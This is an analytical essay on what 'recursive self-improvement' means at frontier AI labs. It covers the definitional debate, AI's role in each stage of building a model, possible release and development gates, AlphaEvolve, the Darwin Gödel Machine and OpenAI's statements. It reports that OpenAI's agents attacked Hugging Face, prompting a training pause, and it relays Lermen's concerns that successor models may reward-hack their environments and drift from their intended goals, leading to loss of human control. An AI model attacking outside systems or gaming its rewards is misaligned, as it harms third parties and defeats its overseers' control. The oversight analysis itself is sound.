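# Recursive self-improvement in frontier AI labs: what speakers mean by it, and the 2025 debate over pursuing it

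## How a frontier model is built, and where AI can take part

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system helps to make a better one, which then helps to make the next, and so on. Theorists have discussed RSI for decades, and since 2025 it has also been a practical matter at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. People at these companies now give their models a large share of the work of making later ones, and they disagree about whether this already counts as RSI.

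Much of the disagreement comes from the definition. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote of RSI that "we are not there yet". At about the same time, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, as quoted in DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). The two companies had fairly similar facts. Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the code it was merging in May 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in April that his company's models wrote or co-wrote a similar share.

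Favaro and Clark use a strict reading, reserving "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, the next model, fully autonomously. On a loose reading, RSI has begun once AI does a real part of the work of making better AI, and the better AI takes over that part in the next round. Two people can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun and both be right by their own definitions. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which lists, with dates, what writers have meant by the term, quotes Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describing two versions himself. In "maximalist" RSI, an AI system designs its successor by itself, and in "prosaic" RSI, the AI labs become more productive and the speed-up compounds.

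The argument behind recursive self-improvement dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument assumes such a machine already exists. Today's models beat people at some parts of building an AI model and do poorly at others, so what the argument implies about them depends on which parts they do well and how much those parts matter.

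### From a research question to a release

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The training itself is mostly computation, and people spend their time on the work around it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, divides this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power ("compute"). Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. The jobs overlap, but the distinction is useful because AI has so far taken on more of the engineering than the research.

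Building a frontier model is less tidy than any list of steps suggests. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an inventory of more than sixty tasks by the research institute Epoch AI, does not sort them by stage of training, because tasks such as writing code for experiments turn up at every stage and real training is more tangled than the usual two-stage picture. This section still goes through the stages in order because they are the points where someone could stop the work.

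The work starts with someone deciding what to try, such as a new training method or a way to make the model better at long tasks. Models can propose ideas but seem to do little of the deciding. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Anthropic likewise reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. OpenAI's figure may understate the agents' influence because it counts tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write, and a one-line suggestion about what to try next uses very few tokens but could redirect a month of work.

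The next step is writing the code that runs the training, spreads it over many chips, and carries out small experiments to test whether an idea is worth using in the main run. AI does a great deal of this work. At Anthropic, a person still sets the goal, but Claude can take a loosely specified problem and work out the method. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they go in. The company estimates in retrospect that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People review code too, but slowly enough that Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck. People also judge which experimental results are good enough to build on.

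The model also needs an enormous amount of text, code and other data, and someone has to collect it and throw out the worst of it. The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from 2024, named data generation and curation as promising work for AI. By 2025 companies were using language models at massive scale to filter training data, according to Toner and colleagues. People write instructions that say what counts as good data, and a model applies them to far more text than any person could read. A flaw in those instructions would be hard to spot by looking at samples.

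In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across all that data. This stage requires little new code but a lot of monitoring. Epoch AI's inventory includes monitoring a run, catching problems as they emerge and fixing them, and agents can do some of this. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. People still decide whether to commit the compute to a run of this size and whether to continue when the results disappoint.

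After pretraining comes reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. Each task needs an environment, which is a practice setting with a way to tell success from failure. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Models also grade the answers. AI's role in this stage matters more than it would have a few years ago because capability gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites the international scientific report of that name. People choose what the training should reward, at least in outline, but they may not closely check each environment when AI tools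 have built a thousand of them.

Staff evaluate the model throughout this process, and more intensively towards the end. They test what it can do, including things they don't want it to be able to do, such as breaking into computer systems. An AI system can write test questions, run the tests and grade the results. For its figures on how often Claude completes a coding task, Anthropic uses a Claude model as the judge, which is practical but a little circular. People decide which tests count and what result should stop the work. A level of ability that a company sets in advance as a stopping point is called a capability threshold.

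Next comes internal deployment, in which the company uses the model for its own work. Toner and colleagues found that researchers frequently begin working with new models before the public gets them. Anthropic's chart of code output per engineer marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, separately from its launch. Internal deployment completes the RSI loop, because the new model can now write code, build environments and run experiments for its successor. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, though a workday of agent effort may be worth much less than a person's, or on some tasks more.

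The last step is release, when the company offers the model to people outside it. OpenAI states that people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. The loop can continue without release, since a company could in principle keep a model to itself and use it to build the next one.

### Where a gate could stand

A release gate is a check that a model must pass before the company offers it to outsiders. It comes after internal deployment and draws on the evaluations. Its natural purpose is to protect the public from harm the model could cause, for instance by helping people write malware.

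A development gate is a check that a company must pass before it may begin or continue training a model or using it internally. The gate could come before a large pretraining run, before or during RL, or before staff use a new model to work on its successor. For example, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It strengthened its research environments and monitoring during the pause, while other research continued.

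Release gates and development gates both need someone with the authority to say no and enough information to know when to do so. Outsiders have a better chance of observing a release gate, because they can see whether the product comes out, whereas almost everything that matters at a development gate happens inside the company.

### Four questions for each case

An AI might improve itself, its successor, or the tools around it. In the older picture, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" made familiar, a system understands and rewrites itself. Present models mostly don't work that way. Toner and colleagues note that they can use what was in their training data or what someone supplies for the task, but can't build up skills over time. A model that spends a month writing training code is unchanged at the end of it. Its work instead improves its successor, or tools such as the code reviewer, which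 help both people and models.

*Who sets the goals and accepts the results?* Epoch AI's scale rates AI's part in each task from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Level 5 is autonomy, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 5 the AI would identify a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved. Anthropic said that none of the work it had measured had reached level 5. However, Toner and colleagues expect automated research to leave fewer results that people can read and less time to read them. A person who approves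 work they can't follow has little real control over it.

An improvement compounds only if it raises the rate of later improvements. A better tool can instead speed up work once, after which the work continues at the new, constant pace. The intelligence explosion I. J. Good described requires compounding, and a company can't tell whether that is happening from a speed-up measured on one task at one time.

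The step at which someone could stop the process depends partly on what they want to stop. Stopping a product is different from stopping the research that the product's model is already doing. A person who could in theory refuse may also lack the time or the incentive to do so.

### A 20% speed-up

Suppose a company has a model, A, and is about to train a successor, B. An engineer asks A to make the training code faster and sets a test that the new code must pass. A rewrites parts of the code, times them, tries again, and arrives at a version that runs 20% faster. The engineer reads the change, accepts it and starts the run, which now takes 50 days where it would have taken 60. (Anthropic gives each new Claude a miniature version of this task, and warns against treating the results as real training speed-ups.)

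On the loose reading, this is a round of RSI because an AI system, A, improved the process that makes AI systems, and B arrived sooner as a result. This reading doesn't require A to have done all the work. B will presumably be given the training code to work on next time, and may do better than A did.

On the strict reading, this example isn't RSI, because A did not design B. People chose B's data and training method, picked the task for A, wrote the test, accepted the change and decided to start the run. A was also unchanged, so the example doesn't meet the older definition either, in which the system rewrites itself.

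Clark's prosaic version falls somewhere in between, because it requires a speed-up that compounds, which one round can't establish. If the whole cycle from one model to the next takes 240 days, with 60 for training and 180 for everything else, A's improvement shortens it to 230 days, making it about 4% faster. If B finds another 20%, training drops to about 42 days and the cycle to 222. Even if later models cut the training time to almost nothing, the cycle would still take 180 days unless they also sped up the other work. Toner and colleagues also use 20%, but for the boost to research as a whole, at the start of a scenario that ends in an explosion, with AI making research a thousand times more productive. Their "fizzle" scenario starts out much the same and then levels off, so the first 20% doesn't show which of the two is under way.

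The engineer could have stopped this by rejecting the change, and the company could have stopped it by declining to start the run. A release gate would apply only once B existed, after the faster code had already been used in the run. Withholding B from the public would leave that code in place for the next run. The company could also still use B internally to work on the model after it, unless a development gate covered that use too.

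## The older meaning of the phrase and its wider uses

Model A, in the example above, made its successor cheaper to train but did not change itself. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" first described something more direct. The earliest use on Cunningham's list of definitions is in a long paper that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2002 and published as a book chapter in 2007. The paper is about how to build a general intelligence, and RSI appears near the end as one advantage such a machine could have over people.

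### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, imagined a "seed AI", a program designed to understand its own workings and change them. He split any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. In human history, the improver is the brain and the material is culture. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, so culture grows faster and faster, but brains have stayed about the same. He called this process weakly self-improving. Evolution is another example, since it sped up on the way to humans although natural selection itself did not improve. In a strongly self-improving process, the material includes the improver's own mind, so improving the material also makes the improver better at its work.

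Suppose a seed AI rewrites the code that stores and retrieves its memories. If it later becomes cleverer in some other way, through its own work or the programmers', it may be able to improve that code again. Yudkowsky didn't think this process would take off by itself, because while the AI has rewritten only a few small parts of itself, the second-round gains are small next to what the programmers contribute. He wrote that RSI is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI."

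He also described stages of self-improvement. At the lowest stage, the AI resembles an optimising compiler (a program that translates code for a machine and makes it more efficient), which applies a fixed set of tricks until it runs out of places to use them. Next, it can search for improvements, but each further gain requires exponentially more computing. Later, it can find many possible improvements at any time, but only the programmers' changes are big enough to open up new kinds of improvement. At the last stage he described, the AI's own changes sometimes make it smart enough to find improvements it couldn't find before.

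A separate scale compares the AI's contribution with the programmers'. At one point on this scale, the AI has taken over a significant portion of the work, but almost all the overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. This fairly describes an AI company in 2026, based on what OpenAI and Anthropic report about who writes the code and who decides what to try.

Yudkowsky expected rapid progress mainly because of what he called the ladder question. If climbing one rung lets the AI see enough improvements to reach the next, the process continues without the programmers, and a small first improvement can have a huge effect. He compared it to a row of dominoes, where the outcome depends on how they are arranged. A machine also has practical advantages over a brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips execute billions of steps. An AI can take on more hardware,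 and it could have something like a sense organ for code. He wrote that a human programmer is like a painter with no visual cortex, working one pixel at a time. He also saw no reason for progress to pause at the human level, since that is just the point evolution happened to reach.

Still, in 2002 he admitted to having no idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go from there. He was bolder in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 1 December 2008. It argued that if a process that is good at developing other processes is turned on itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an explosive take-off. He thought anything like human-scale progress was very unlikely, because it would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate.

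In *Hard Takeoff*, another of his posts, Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the path of self-improvement, since recursion would amplify even small irregularities in it. A reader objected that if the path is unpredictable, Yudkowsky couldn't rule out a slow one. The objection seems right, because although he gave a good reason to expect the outcome to depend heavily on small differences, that alone doesn't favour a takeoff of days over one of years.

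### How the phrase loosened

Yudkowsky's definition combines a system that understands itself with a loop in which each improvement to its design makes it a better designer. Later writers kept the loop but put less emphasis on self-understanding. Cunningham quotes Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that "an early version of the AI could design an improved version of itself" and that this "process of recursive self-improvement" might continue until it results in an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's wording could mean either that the AI modifies its own running code or that it designs a new machine to replace it.

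The philosopher David Chalmers had already made an argument in 2010 that did not depend on self-modification. It uses a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. By 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were defining the critical threshold as AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Unlike most of the terms on Cunningham's list, RSI caught on beyond the people who coined it, and by the time Favaro and Clark used it in June 2026, it meant designing a successor.

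### Lermen's objection

Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to people saying RSI whenever AI automates AI research, and he counts OpenAI's stated goal as an example. He argues that this usage loses an important part of what Yudkowsky meant in 2008, an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, or "rewriting your own source code in RAM". In that account, the decisive step is when the process that designs the mind merges with the mind itself. Lermen's example is an AI that realises its working memory is too small for research and directly edits it.

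Current models can't do this because they have no special insight into how they work. A model might be able to identify that it loses track during long tasks, but not how to fix the problem. If it does AI research, it works from the outside, much as human researchers do, by curating data, tuning parameters and improving RL environments until evaluation scores rise.

This makes the feedback slower, because a seed AI can use its edited memory at once, while a change to training data has to wait for training. Lermen also thinks the process is more likely to derail. The next generation of models might reward-hack the environments that a less capable generation designed, finding ways to score well without doing what the designers intended.

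He then discusses alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. A seed AI would probably understand how its own preferences are encoded, which could make it easier to preserve them while changing everything else. A model that trains a successor lacks that understanding, so it faces much the same alignment problem that people face now. The successor faces it too when it trains the next model, so each generation could drift further from the original goals.

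Lermen expects automated AI research to speed up AI development substantially. He also expects RSI in the narrow sense eventually, for example if automated researchers discover architectures that are easier to interpret. He thinks both processes lead by default to loss of human control and "the end of the world".

At an AI company, the improver is the whole research organisation, people and models together, and what it improves is the next model. Although these are different systems, the organisation becomes more capable once staff use the new model for research. This fits Yudkowsky's definition of a strongly self-improving process, at least to the extent that the models' share of the work affects progress, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the models' weights. The gains are not immediate, however, because the company benefits from a better model only once per cycle, or about three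 times in two years in the 240-day example.

The best reply to Lermen comes from Good's argument, which requires a machine that designs machines better than people do, but not one that understands itself. Human researchers also have little insight into the weights of their models, yet they have improved the models a great deal. A more capable researcher could presumably do more by the same trial and error. Yudkowsky seems to have been comfortable with this broader reading. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) summarised Good's thesis as a machine that could "build a smarter version of itself". Even in 2002 he allowed that a process without general cognition might in theory start a chain of improvements, because evolution had managed without it.

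This reply answers the claim that AI-automated research can't be recursive, and Lermen accepts that the basic loop still stands. It gives less support to the prediction of a sudden take-off, because much of Yudkowsky's case for one rested on an AI that can read and edit its own mind, and that reasoning doesn't apply to an organisation that has to train each new model. The reply also leaves the alignment point unanswered, which may be the more important half of the objection. When a model trains a successor, someone has to make the system's goals carry over, and the available methods aren't reliable. Someone who hears "self-improvement" could easily assume that the goals carry over automatically.

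### AlphaEvolve

Two research systems that people often cite as examples of self-improving AI appeared in May 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the larger one, an agent that searches for better algorithms. A user gives it a problem description, a starting program (usually a simple one) and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate solutions. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and puts some of the better ones into a prompt for Google's Gemini models, which write altered versions. The fast Gemini Flash generates many ideas, while the stronger Gemini Pro produces fewer, deeper suggestions. The evaluator scores the results, and the scores determine which programs go into later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), on the system's use in mathematics, compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying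 the mutations.

An AlphaEvolve run changes only the programs in the population. The evaluator and the Gemini models that write the programs stay the same throughout. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, says the cycle "repeats recursively". This is true in that each round starts from the previous round's results, but in Yudkowsky's terms the process is weakly self-improving because the improver is constant.

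Each problem had an evaluator that scored the solutions, so the results are fairly easy to interpret. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and Google had used the rule for over a year when it announced the system. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which according to Google DeepMind improved on a method from 1969. The team also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

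The case for calling AlphaEvolve self-improving is that it sped up the training of Gemini, which it runs on. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one kernel (a small, heavily used piece of low-level code) 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of that time. As Google DeepMind points out, Gemini had therefore helped to train later versions of itself.

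It is the same kind of case as the engineer's 20% speed-up, but much smaller. Taking 1% off a 60-day run saves about 14 hours, and a model that finishes training 14 hours sooner isn't better at finding the next kernel. The labour AlphaEvolve saved is a stronger argument for compounding. Optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, which also makes later attempts quicker. Google DeepMind didn't measure whether this changed the overall pace of its research.

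People also did more of the work than the description of the loop suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts put significant effort over many months into discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide the system towards valid solutions. A mathematician may know what counts as a good answer and still struggle to write a program that recognises one. Much of a problem's difficulty can lie in the evaluator, which AlphaEvolve doesn't write.

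### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the older meaning by describing a program that edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for an AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues' system instead makes a change and then tests whether it helped.

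The program is a coding agent, which is a language model plus surrounding code, called the harness or scaffolding, that gives it tools and instructions. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new agents. The chosen agent analyses logs of its own performance on a benchmark, proposes a feature it lacks and implements it in its own code, which produces a new agent. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The experiment ran for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one benchmark.

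Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the self-modification, and the model itself never changed. The agents also couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training script and train a new model, but they left this for later because of the computing it would take.

The researchers measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in existing Python projects, and on Polyglot, whose tasks cover several programming languages and mostly involve writing a solution from scratch. Because testing every agent on every task would have been expensive, they gave each new agent 10 SWE-bench tasks, then 50 more if it passed the first set, and only the strongest went on to a total of 200. The best SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

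On Polyglot it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The search selected the winner partly for doing well on those 50 tasks, so some of the 38.0% was probably due to luck or overfitting to them. The SWE-bench figure may be slightly too high for the same reason.

The agents came up with sensible improvements. They learned to view a file by line instead of all at once, to replace a specific string instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Most of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini the improvement was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. The gains carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The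 agent evolved on SWE-bench reached 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting score, while the one evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent, rather than the improved ones, made all the modifications. That version's scores rose early and then levelled off quickly, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the full system's changes made its agents better at making further changes, which is what separates strong self-improvement from weak.

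The full system's scores rose over 80 rounds, but that isn't evidence of an explosion, in which each round would bring a larger gain than the last. Another version, without the archive, also did worse because it could build only on its latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. Some of the improvement therefore came from a search procedure that people designed and the agents couldn't change.

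The experiment also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. That's plausible when self-improvement consists of editing code, but an agent could get better at coding without getting better at improving itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure taken over an agent's whole line of descendants, called a clade. Other researchers have worked on the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

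Whether any of this counts as RSI depends on the scale used. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the theory before systems like these existed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with a scale of three levels. A program at the first level alters its code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. The Darwin Gödel Machine has features of both weak and strong RSI, since its agents got better at editing themselves but did so within a fixed framework.

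### What researchers mean by self-improvement

Research papers also use "self-improvement" for much more modest things. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, tried to sort out the vocabulary by classifying 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 according to what each system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, covers improvement during use, such as a model revising its own draft or an agent rewriting its harness. In another 340, a model generates data or rewards for its own training. In 318, the system improves the evaluator, such as a judge or a checker that decides what counts as better. Only 139 deal with AI doing research, and the remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

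They also asked who validates the improvement. In nearly all the papers, an automatic signal guides the changes while people audit the outcomes. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement, or improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. They reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also modify the criteria or the improvement process. By this definition, both AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine look bounded, because neither could change the test it had to pass.

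The survey's main finding is that self-improvement works about as well as its evaluator. It works best where a proof checker or test suite can check the answer, and worst where a model has only its own opinion to go on. An earlier study cited in the survey found that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse by trying. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 systems that modify themselves in a closed loop, 31 of which worked towards a target that a machine could check. But it included only systems with a numerical result on a named benchmark, which probably tilts the count towards checkable problems.

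Deciding what an AI company should work on next is far from a checkable problem. Chen and colleagues separate verifying whether a research direction succeeded, which better evaluators could help with, from choosing what is worth evaluating in the first place. They don't think their ranking of evaluators captures that choice at all. This might explain why AI companies report so much automation in writing code and so little in high-level planning.

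The survey's counts are only rough. One person classified the papers, 74% of them were posted in 2026, and about one in seven of the papers from a supplementary search were off topic. A more serious gap is that the survey covers the leading AI companies, where the most advanced work happens, only through what they publish.

Researchers haven't settled on one definition since. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey from October, defines RSI as a process in which a system helps modify itself, keeps the modifications and uses the revised version in later rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly fits that definition. Chen and colleagues call the same system bounded self-refinement. Lermen would probably say it edits the tools around a mind it doesn't understand.

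### Journalists, start-ups and companies

The phrase has spread further outside research. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, from January 2026, applied it to models that "learn as they go". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told Axios that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild" after training. Researchers usually call this continual learning, and it needn't be recursive, because a model could learn a customer's filing system over six months without getting any better at learning.

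It would still be a problem for a release gate, because the model in use in June would differ from the one that passed the check in January. Other checks would have to continue after release.

The same article reported that Richard Socher, an AI researcher and chief executive of You.com, was starting a company to work on RSI. GV, one of the venture capital firms that led the early funding round for the company, announced in *Recursive Superintelligence*, a post named after it, that the round was $650 million and valued the company at $4.65 billion. Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, is a co-founder, and four of his co-authors on that paper work there.

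The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a difficulty with the argument that AI can improve itself because "AI is code, and now AI can code". Much of what an AI can do is in its weights, and a model can't edit those the way it edits a Python file. It would have to write better training code and then do a training run, which costs money.

GV also writes that the system learns to identify its own limitations and write its own benchmarks. If that works, the system would go beyond Chen and colleagues' bounded category, because it would help define what counts as better. The announcement is an investor's description of a plan and gives no experimental results.

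Company leaders have been vaguer. In a public letter in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly so far. He gave no example, so he could have meant models that write training code, models that learn from their own outputs, or something else. These would call for quite different precautions.

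The policy writer Dean Ball gave the phrase a more specific meaning in a two-part essay in February 2026. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), which he wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, uses the example of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI claimed had helped to engineer itself. OpenAI's researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, and had used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones.

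The word "itself" is imprecise here, as it would be for model A, even if the version that helped and the version that benefited share a name. The case resembles what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a "larval version" of RSI the year before. Ball called these "the early stages" and expected the scale of automation to grow considerably within a year.

The table puts the main uses to the four questions from the first section.

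| Use of the phrase | What improves | Who sets goals and accepts results | Does a gain speed up later gains? | Where someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI (2002) | The system itself, including the algorithm it runs on | Programmers at first, then increasingly the AI | Yes, if each gain reveals enough new ones | While progress still depends on the programmers |
| Bostrom's definition (2014) | An improved version of the AI | The AI does the designing; approval is left open | Possibly, up to an intelligence explosion | Before the improved version starts designing |
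| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Algorithms, including some used to train later models | People write the problem and the evaluator | Perhaps a little, by saving engineers' time | When engineers decide whether to adopt a result |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's own harness; the model stays fixed | Researchers choose the benchmark, and scores guide selection | Some evidence: progress levelled off when the improver stayed fixed | At any round, by halting the sandboxed run |
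| Zuckerberg's letter (2025) | "AI systems", unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Learning after training (2026) | The model already in use | Depends on the product | Not necessarily | After release, by switching off the learning |
| Recursive Superintelligence (2026) | The system's code and its benchmarks | The founders set the first goal; the system would write its own tests | That is the aim; no results yet | Inside the company, during development |
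| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Later versions of the same model | OpenAI's researchers | Not shown | During training, or before staff use an early version |

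## What OpenAI said it was building

OpenAI made several public statements about AI building AI between June 2025 and November 2026, including the claim about GPT-5.3-Codex. The company meant different things by recursive self-improvement (RSI) across these statements, even in two texts it published on the same day.

### "A larval version"

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, that existing AI tools would help people find new scientific insights and build better AI systems. He conceded that this wasn't the same as an AI system "completely autonomously updating its own code", but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

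Altman compared the present with something close to Yudkowsky's seed AI, and he admitted that the present fell short. He described researchers with better tools. But a larva grows into an adult animal, so his metaphor implies that this use of tools will grow into AI that rewrites itself. Altman didn't argue for that, and if Lermen is right, researchers using better tools and AI rewriting itself are quite different processes.

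His evidence for a speed-up was that scientists said they were two or three times as productive as before AI. These are self-reports and cover scientists in general, not AI researchers specifically. On compounding, he wrote that the rate of progress would be very different if AI let people do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month, but he didn't estimate how likely this was. He also mentioned loops outside research, such as AI revenue paying for more data centres and robots building more robots.

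The essay doesn't cover who would direct the automated research or at what point anyone could stop it. Altman suggested solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he didn't say who would judge whether alignment had been solved.

His disclaimer was easy to miss in some of the coverage. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, an article for Fortune, quoted it in full in the body of the text. But according to the photo caption at the top, Altman had written that humanity had "passed the event horizon" at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman did write that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but Fortune added the part about AI improving itself. The addition had some basis because, as Kahn explained, "takeoff" means roughly that in AI circles. Still, anyone who read only the caption would have thought Altman had made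 a claim that he had taken care not to make.

The headline added that new research supported Altman, referring to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own harness. It's a poor match for his claim, which was about people using AI tools. He had distinguished that from an AI updating its own code.

### An intern by 2026, a researcher by 2028

OpenAI (2025) gave dates for two internal goals in a livestream on 28 October, the day it announced a new corporate structure. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company planned to have AI "research interns" by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a large amount of compute. By March 2028, it wanted a "fully automated AI researcher" capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Altman called this the core thrust of the research programme. Both men hedged the dates,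 and Altman recalled that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably".

Pachocki measured progress by how long a task would take a person. He put the models of the time at about five hours, citing their results in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest in which they matched the best human contestants. But contest problems have known answers and a program to check them, so five hours of contest programming is probably much easier for a model than five hours of research. He expected further gains from letting models think for longer, and said it should be acceptable to use entire data centres on a problem that really matters, such as a scientific breakthrough.

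Pachocki defined the intern as a system that would meaningfully speed up people's work, and the AI researcher by what it could do without people. He didn't say how large a speed-up would count as meaningful, or who would choose the AI researcher's projects or approve its results. He also didn't say whether one AI researcher would make the next one arrive sooner, although he described the general aim as AI systems that accelerate the development of future AI systems.

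Neither man used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" when presenting the targets. It came up later, when someone asked about working with other AI companies. According to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, a viewer's notes on the livestream, the answer was that the whole world might one day want to study the matter together "before we hit a recursive self improvement phase". In June, Altman had seen a larval version in current tools, while the October answer treated RSI as a phase still to come. The two statements are compatible, since an early form can exist before the full one. But the October answer suggests stopping just before the phase begins, which would only work if people could recognise that moment in advance.

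Journalists described the AI researcher in different ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described a system that could run independent research projects, which is close to Pachocki's wording. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, expected it to conduct original scientific research from start to finish. The Information's description, "AI that can conduct research to improve itself", is the closest of the three to RSI, but Pachocki had talked about developing future systems.

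The intern target became more specific over the following months. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), in MIT Technology Review, described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. The 2028 researcher had become a system of many agents, and Pachocki spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center". Task length is easier to test than "meaningful" acceleration, but an agent could complete tasks of several days without speeding up the company much, for example if people then spent days checking its work.

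OpenAI also raised recursive self-improvement in a November 2025 policy statement and in "Hello World", the first post on its alignment blog. The post started a public dispute in December.

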